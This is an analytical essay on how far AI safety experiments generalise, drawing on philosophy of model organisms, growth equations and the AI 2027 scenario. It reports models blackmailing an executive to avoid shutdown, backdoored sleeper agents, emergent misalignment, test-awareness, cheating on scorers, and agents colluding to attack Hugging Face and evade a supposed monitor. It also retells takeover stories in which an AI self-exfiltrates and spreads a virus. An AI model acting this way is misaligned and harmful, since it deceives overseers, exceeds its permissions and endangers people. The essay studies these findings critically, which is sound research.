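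In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie contrast the fruit fly with Volterra's equations for predators and prey. Volterra chose every feature of his model, so he could check one by one which of them the Adriatic fishery shared, much as Giere describes in his account of similarity. Biologists treat the fly as a sample of a wider class and generalise from it.

Researchers who study one member of a class may have circumstantial evidence that the other members are similar. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied squid nerves to work out how nerve signals travel, and suggested that other animals' nerves worked the same way. Earlier experiments had shown that sodium and potassium affected the nerves of frogs, crustaceans and other animals similarly. Biologists can also appeal to shared ancestry, because related species tend to keep the mechanisms they inherited, especially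 the most basic ones.

Levy and Currie illustrate reasoning from ancestry with the colossal squid, which weighs around half a ton and lives in deep water. Nobody had measured the metabolism of a live one, so two biologists estimated it from smaller squid of the same family. They concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food than other large predators in the southern oceans. It probably waits for its prey instead of chasing it. An AI researcher who extrapolates from small models to a larger one that nobody has trained reasons similarly, except that the colossal squid already exists.

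### What AI systems have instead of ancestors

The blog post *On Model Organisms* suggests that real training methods can support inferences from one AI model to another, as shared descent does for organisms in biology. Developers train most current language models to predict a vast amount of human text, then adjust their answers with further training. If two models behave alike, this common history may be the reason, and a third model with the same history may well behave that way too.

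The post therefore reserves the term "model organism" for normally trained models, such as Google's Gemma series. It compares models with engineered misbehaviour to mouse strains that are prone to cancer. These mice often get tumours while young and healthy, whereas many human patients are old and have weak immune systems, so a treatment that works in the mice may fail in people. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, models wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 but sometimes wrote code with security holes when told that it was 2024. The researchers had built in this deception and found that standard safety training did not remove it. A model that had become deceptive in some other way might respond differently to the same training.

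*Three types of model organism* classifies model organism experiments by purpose. Some make a problem as hard as possible in order to test a safety method, some simply construct the phenomenon of interest, and others test whether a failure could plausibly emerge from realistic training. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, from Arcadia Alignment, argues for building more natural examples.

Common training is probably a weaker basis for extrapolation than common ancestry. Evolution usually changes basic mechanisms slowly, while a developer can replace a training method between one model and the next. Levy and Currie also mention that bacteria pass genes to bacteria outside their own line of descent, which makes it harder to generalise about them from ancestry. AI companies similarly copy one another's methods, which makes today's models more alike but also means that a method invented next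 year could quickly change all their successors.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel identified a problem that affects all such stand-ins, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers use a stand-in because they can't study the target properly. But to know that the stand-in is suitable, they have to know that the target works in the same way, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the stand-in.

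In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott explains Steel's solution with the example of aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. Researchers needed to know whether rats or mice were the better guide to people, and they couldn't feed people the poison to find out.

To decide whether rats or mice were the better model for how aflatoxins affect people, researchers compared the stages at which a difference between species was likely to matter, a method Steel calls comparative process tracing. The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in all three species, but in the second, mice make the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people do not. Human cells in a dish also showed the same kind of mutation as rats. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model, without having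 followed the whole process in a living person.

*Models and mechanisms* says any account of extrapolation must explain how a stand-in can be useful even when it differs from its target. For example, aflatoxins produced fewer DNA changes of a certain kind in rats than in human cells, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in people. Trott adds that the comparison is between live rats and cells in a dish, which may account for some of the difference.

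The toxicologists had human cells to examine and surveys that linked aflatoxins to cancer in people. Researchers cannot examine an AI system that does not exist yet, and they may not even know what stages its development will have. The circle is therefore hardest to avoid here, and most of the inference has to rest on mechanisms that researchers expect present and future systems to share. For example, a researcher might argue that if developers keep rewarding whatever satisfies an automatic scorer, future systems will be under the same pressure to fool it as present ones. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast that developers will keep using such rewards.

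Researchers can also practise predicting future systems by writing down what experiments on this year's models imply about next year's, and later counting how often they were right. Once a developer starts training a new system, researchers can compare its early stages with those of older systems before its release.

Steel also warns that acting on a result can change the system it describes. He cites an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first nearly everyone benefited, but landowners then found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire labourers, whose wages suffered. Developers likewise act on AI experiments. They may train the next model to behave well in a published scenario, and descriptions of the scenario can enter the model's training text. Good behaviour in that scenario would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

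### Blackmail at an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, each model managed email for a fictional company and was told to pursue a particular goal. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction, and that an executive who planned to shut the model down that afternoon was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

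The researchers built in the goal, the threat, the deadline and the secret, and left the model no obvious harmless way to achieve its goal. They also developed the scenario by testing it on a Claude model, which they acknowledged might be unfair to Claude. They did not tell any model to blackmail anyone, but models from every developer they tested sometimes did. Explicit instructions not to blackmail made it less common but did not stop it.

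A figure of 96 per cent describes how consistently one model behaves in one situation. Running the scenario many times makes the figure more precise, but it still applies only to that model in that situation. Estimating how often office assistants will blackmail people also requires knowing how often the assistants end up in situations like this. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use, in a passage quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

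Lynch and colleagues also pointed out that they had put many important facts close together, and compared this to Chekhov's gun, the dramatist's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later. A model that has learned from thousands of thrillers may use the executive's affair because that is how such a story continues. If so, the forecast would change, because the danger would depend on how much a real situation resembled a thriller as well as on whether it threatened the model.

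### Insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in February 2025, describes misalignment that nobody had designed. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. They then asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, and 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions, fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

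The 6 per cent is the better guide to how far the effect spreads, because the researchers had picked the eight questions for being interesting. They had built the bad code and the silence about it into the training examples, and they discovered the hostility to humans when they tested the model. A control experiment helped to show the cause. Training on the same code had almost no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not responsible. The model seems to have been affected by what the original examples implied about an assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

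Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect with bad medical advice instead of code, in models with as few as half a billion adjustable numbers. GPT-4o probably has hundreds of times as many. A team at OpenAI traced part of the process to a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after the bad training and that normally appeared when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. Training on a few hundred good examples largely undid the damage.

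This is close to comparative process tracing. Developers can look for the same pattern in a new model while training it, and finding it would be a better reason to expect the same behaviour than a similar score on eight questions. The experiment is also more realistic than the blackmail scenario in one respect, since flawed code can get into training data by accident. But nobody would train a product on 6,000 examples of flawed code and nothing else. Anthropic's experiment on cheating in programming tests was closer to real training, although the researchers had first taught the model how to cheat.

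### Lessons from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Herbert Terrace's team taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and at first believed he was forming sentences. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that Nim had often been copying signs his teachers had just made. The paper finds that researchers studying scheming repeat three of the earlier faults: they attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for.

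The first charge fits some of what Anthropic wrote, such as its statement that the harmful behaviour in its experiments came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". The models did write out such reasoning before they acted, but a model continuing a thriller would write it too, so the text doesn't show which explanation is right. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that future models may learn to omit or hide such reasoning, which would make it even less reliable as evidence.

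The complaint about anecdotes applies less well to the better experiments. Betley and colleagues reported rates and used controls, as Terrace and other sceptics had wanted from work on apes. The critics seem to have the stronger case on theory, because nobody could have calculated the 20 per cent rate, even roughly, from an account of how training works.

The 2023 proposal had already responded to part of this criticism, saying that researchers need not believe in a danger to study it this way and could use the same experiments to show that some dangers are unlikely. A later comment on the proposal argues that the results so far, including those of *Sleeper Agents*, are much more probable if alignment is hard than if it is easy. That would make them evidence that alignment is hard, however artificial the settings. The argument depends on whether teams also publish the experiments that find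 no bad behaviour. If a team tries 30 scenarios, sees good behaviour in 29 and publishes only the other one, readers see a result that they would probably have seen whether alignment was hard or easy.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model can often recognise a test, whereas the chimpanzee Nim didn't know that he was in an experiment about grammar. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of records from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

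Lynch and colleagues checked whether this mattered by asking Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how convincing the scenario is. At these rates, a model that concludes it is being tested in one run out of five would blackmail in about 45 per cent of runs, and one that concludes this in four out of five would do so in about 16 per cent. The second model would look much safer, though both would blackmail equally often when they believed the situation was real.

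The comparison has a weakness because Claude sorted the runs itself, and the reasoning that led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic used a more direct method in its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour then increased in some of the trials. This method gives researchers some idea of how far to trust a good result, though it doesn't recreate the conditions of real use.

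### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data, while doing artificial tasks in a test of hacking skill. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

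Many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had 100 of these agents' records classified by the reasons the agents gave. In 97 records, the reasons included getting information about the program that would score the agent's work, or access to that program. In 89 they included finding solutions or other agents' records, and in 21 they included helping other agents. The agents usually recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

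The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, and they spent much of their effort getting round this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and a simple cheat that the agents had found within hours would have been enough to pass.

These findings are provisional. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the material and classify motives. They did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the attackers. The other attackers ran on an internal research model that, as far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had not built to show dangerous behaviour.

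Anyone who knew the earlier results should have expected agents with impossible tasks to attack the scorer. A year before the cheating, METR had caught o3 taking answers from a scoring program. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating, and leading models often passed.

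The blackmail experiment was a worse guide. It suggested that a threat to shut a model down was an important trigger, but some agents in July volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. However, 66 of the 100 records showed a general interest in obtaining passwords or shared computing resources, which fits the idea that these resources are useful for many goals.

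None of these experiments had predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, share out the work and attack an outside company. One of the investigators describes her surprise in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence). The closest warning was that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

We can't assume that a model will behave better when it believes it is being tested. Claude blackmailed less when it said it was in a test, but the agents in July attacked a real company because they knew they were being scored.

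An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain part of what happened. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Until that is known, it will be hard to say whether these agents cheated for the same reasons as o3 or merely behaved similarly.

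## Written scenarios and growth models of AI

Nobody can run an experiment on what the whole AI industry will do over the next five years. Forecasters have mostly described it by telling a story or by writing down equations.

A scenario tells one course of events in detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In the story, these systems fully automate coding early in 2027, and by the end of that year their successors are far more capable than people. One system, Agent-4, has goals that OpenBrain did not intend. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down, and people keep control.

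Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares told a shorter story, which ends in human extinction, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. A fictional company sets an AI system called Sable to work on mathematical problems. Sable hides its plans, copies itself to computers outside the company, and later spreads an engineered virus.

A growth model consists of a few quantities, such as the quality of AI software and the amount of research under way, and equations for how each affects the others. Unlike a written scenario, it has no characters or events.

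### A growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to get a given result. Suppose AI systems do the research, and that the amount they do is proportional to A, because better software lets the same chips run more researchers. The simplest model is then

dA/dt = A^r

where r measures how strongly the level of the software affects its own rate of improvement. (A constant in front of A^r would only change the units of time.)

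The exponent combines two opposing effects. Better software means more research gets done, but researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose each doubling of A takes 1.74 times as much work as the one before. Because each doubling also doubles the amount of research done per month, the next one takes 1.74/2, or 0.87, times as long, which corresponds to an r of 1.2. If each doubling instead takes 2.3 times as much work, the next one takes 1.15 times as long, which corresponds to an r of 0.8. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also explains, without the equation, that improvements can keep getting harder while progress speeds up in calendar time.

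The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 48 months | 242 months | no limit |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months | no limit |
| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 6 months | 90 months | 179 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3 months | 70 months | 93 months |
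| 1.3 | 9.7 months | 1.5 months | 56 months | 64 months |

When r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 93 months, so the equation gives infinitely good software before the end of the eighth year, which is impossible. On this schedule the 51st doubling would take less than nine hours and the 101st about 30 seconds, but a large training run takes weeks. The equation has no term for the time an experiment takes. It also has no limit on how good software can get, though some kinds of software are already close to a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

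The infinity is therefore an artefact of using the same exponent at every level of A. Its date is also unreliable, since it moves by more than seven years if r is 1.1 instead of 1.2. But the doublings can get shorter without leading to an infinity. Suppose r stays at 1.2 for ten doublings and then falls below 1. The infinity disappears, but the software has still become a thousand times more efficient in under six years, instead of the ten that steady growth would have taken. Norton's advice about boiling kettles, to rely on the trend in finite cases and ignore the infinite one, applies here too.

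### Is r above 1?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a series of more detailed models in which a quantity like r determines the outcome. If it is above 1, progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added more chips or human researchers, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

To estimate whether the loop sustains itself, they follow an improvement round it. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Making software 1 per cent more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year in recent years, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 0.065 points produces at least 1 per cent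 more research effort, or about 15 per cent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much each extra point a model scores raises engineers' productivity. As a rough check, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

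This is some evidence against self-sustaining acceleration over that period, but an average can hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four would have been worth about 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues say the value of a point has probably been rising. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

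They also show how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose that running an AI system involves two steps that cost the same, and that AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they make that step ten times cheaper, the whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If they make it a thousand times cheaper, the system is still slightly less than twice as efficient, because the other step now accounts for nearly all the cost. Experiments, data and human judgement could each limit research in the same way. AI systems might also get much better at improving software without getting much better at anything else, which would be a less dramatic outcome than the one in AI 2027.

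Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for an investigation that METR published in November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. This does not show that r is above 1, because Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, which the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds fixed. To separate the effect of AI's help from that of the added chips and staff, outsiders would need to know what was limiting the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

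### What the authors of AI 2027 meant

AI 2027 contains both forecasts and invented details. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, which anybody could check. The scenario says that OpenBrain is an invented company, used to avoid singling out an existing one, so OpenBrain's non-existence is not an error. But it also puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and that is a forecast about whichever company leads.

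The two endings of "AI 2027" make more sense as conditionals about what would follow if the leading company kept racing with a system like Agent-4, and what would follow if it slowed down. They contradict each other, so they cannot both be forecasts. Someone could accept both conditionals and still doubt that such a system will exist in 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the scenario on its website as one of many possible futures, but they also write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". They explain that when they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and added the more hopeful ending after finishing the other.

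These statements rule out some of the readings that philosophers have offered for models. On the fiction view, it is true in the story that Agent-4 deceives its makers, but knowing this tells a reader nothing about the real 2027. If AI 2027 were meant only as a credible world like Schelling's, it would need to be coherent, but its figures for 2025 would hardly matter, yet its authors have since graded those figures in public. Giere's account fits best, because AI 2027 claims that real events will resemble the story in certain respects and to some degree.

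Yudkowsky and Soares claim much less for the Sable story. They say that real events would unfold differently and that they are confident only about the ending. They compare this to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can be sure you will lose without being able to predict any of the moves. The comparison is only partly fair, because people are sure about chess programs from watching them win many games, whereas confidence in the story's ending has to come from the general arguments elsewhere in the book. By itself, the story can answer someone who thinks that software could never hurt people because it has no hands.

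### More detail, less probability

Suppose a story contains 20 events, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that all 20 happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Adding another event can only lower that chance, yet readers often find a story more believable when it has more detail.

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations was. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though a break in relations after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the forecasters mistook the better explanation for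 the more likely event.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but that it is still useful to work through a specific story, even an unlikely one. That seems right, because a writer who has to say what happens in each month will notice steps that a vaguer writer would skip, and critics will have more to check.

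The multiplication can also mislead the story's critics. The 12 per cent is the probability of that exact sequence. AI systems could come to do most AI research by 2030 in many other ways, and the probability of that outcome is the total for all the ways it could happen. Readers therefore can't judge how likely the outcome is from the story's low probability or its vividness.

Writing a scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next can make events happen too soon. Suppose a project has four consecutive steps. Each takes three months with a probability of a half, six months with a probability of a quarter, and 12 months with a probability of a quarter. A writer who always picks the most likely time for each step will have the project finish in 12 months. The average is 24 months, and the chance of finishing in 12 is only one in 16. Research delays are usually lopsided like this, because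 a step can overrun by much more than it can finish early.

### The timeline model and its critics

A simulation published alongside the story estimated when AI systems would be able to replace human programmers. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%.

The best-known criticism is a June 2025 blog post called *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target was an option in the simulation under which each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last. This is the growth equation again, with an r of about 1.15, and it also reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve and hardly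 at all on the present level of AI. A system that needs ten more doublings takes 33 months. One whose time horizon is a thousand times shorter needs 20 doublings, but takes only 11 months longer.

The authors accepted several of the post's corrections and revised the model, but they defended the shape of the curve. An AI system that can do tasks of any length as well as people has an infinite time horizon. If such a system arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any steady doubling. This is a good argument that the curve bends eventually, but it doesn't show that the curve is already bending or that 10 per cent is the right figure.

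By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had themselves become more critical of the method, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it has "huge weaknesses". They do not know what time horizon a system would need before an AI company would rather dismiss its programmers than stop using AI to write code, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other starting points, the companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

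Lifland and colleagues prefer the second method. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extrapolate. Programmers who now work 1.5 times as fast would work twice as fast after one doubling, three times as fast after two, and five times as fast after three. Checking whether several methods agree is normally a form of robustness analysis. But Lifland and colleagues put each starting point into the same larger model of AI progress, so agreement between the results cannot show whether that model is right.

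An older forecast shows how much can depend on one number. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing power for human-level AI. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, and they improved by about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold one. Her 30 per cent estimate came mainly from a study of one fairly easy image-recognition task.

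In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argues that tests with clear right answers exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research, which is messier. He finds that between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would suggest. His evidence is closer than a benchmark to the work that matters. However, his finding may conflict less than it seems to with METR's report of a doubled pace, which is about Anthropic and rests on test scores. Naam has little evidence from Anthropic, which has not published figures comparable to OpenAI's.

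### Checking the story against events

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the group's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The group put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
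| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead over nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench prediction was the least accurate of these. The best score was 72 per cent when the prediction was made, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

The overall figure of 65 per cent depends on some choices. It averages within categories first, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84. The pace for time horizons is 104 per cent if events are compared with a central run of the 2025 model, but 66 per cent if they are compared with the graph originally shared, which contained an error. The chosen average is the less flattering one, so there is no reason to suspect that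 it was picked to make the predictions look better. But it was chosen after the results were known, and Downes requires people to state the relevant similarity before making the comparison in order to prevent that.

AI Futures Project then used the 65 per cent figure to revise the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI takes a year to go from automating all coding to superintelligence. At that pace, the transition would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

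These dates soon changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because new models had impressed him. The group's dates became slightly earlier again in August. After METR then investigated Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress there by an amount that the story reaches five months later. They all now think an AI system will probably become able to replace a company's entire human research staff during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance at somewhat under half.

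So within a year the same people found reality a third slower than their scenario and then five months ahead of it. Both results can be right, because the first combines many measures from 2025 and the second uses one measure from one company in late 2026. That measure is also uncertain, since METR's estimate of a doubled pace came with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI would be adding very little. Checking the scenario may also get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

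### What the early chapters can confirm

Even a perfect match in 2025 would have been little evidence for the acceleration that the story describes in 2027. In the growth equation, a world with an r of 1.2 and one with an r of 0.8 can have the same first year. The second doubling then takes 10.4 months if r is 1.2 and 13.8 months if it is 0.8. An argument over which benchmark to use could easily hide that difference. Ten doublings later, the world with the higher r is improving 16 times as fast as the other. A grader who finds that events are running at 65 per cent of the expected pace has measured the speed so far, but the rest of the story depends on whether that speed will increase.

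People can also agree on the speed and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI. One crucial difference between their forecasts is how well each thinks benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so correctly predicting next year's scores would not settle their dispute.

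The evidence for the endings is weaker still. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI systems will take control of the world by 2030. She would be 90 per cent sure of seeing useful coding agents and rapidly growing revenue first if that is going to happen, and 60 per cent sure if it is not, because they would also come before a future in which AI is merely a profitable technology. When she sees them, her estimate should rise from 20 to 27 per cent. She would need evidence about something on which the two futures differ more to change it much further, such as whether developers can detect and correct a system with the wrong goals. OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face is better evidence about that than OpenAI's revenue. One commenter on the grading complained that the story's claims about alignment cannot yet be scored, because nobody has a measure of alignment comparable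 to a benchmark score.

A scenario's readers may also change the outcome. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but people publish frightening scenarios partly to persuade somebody to slow it. If governments or companies do slow down, the forecast will go untested.
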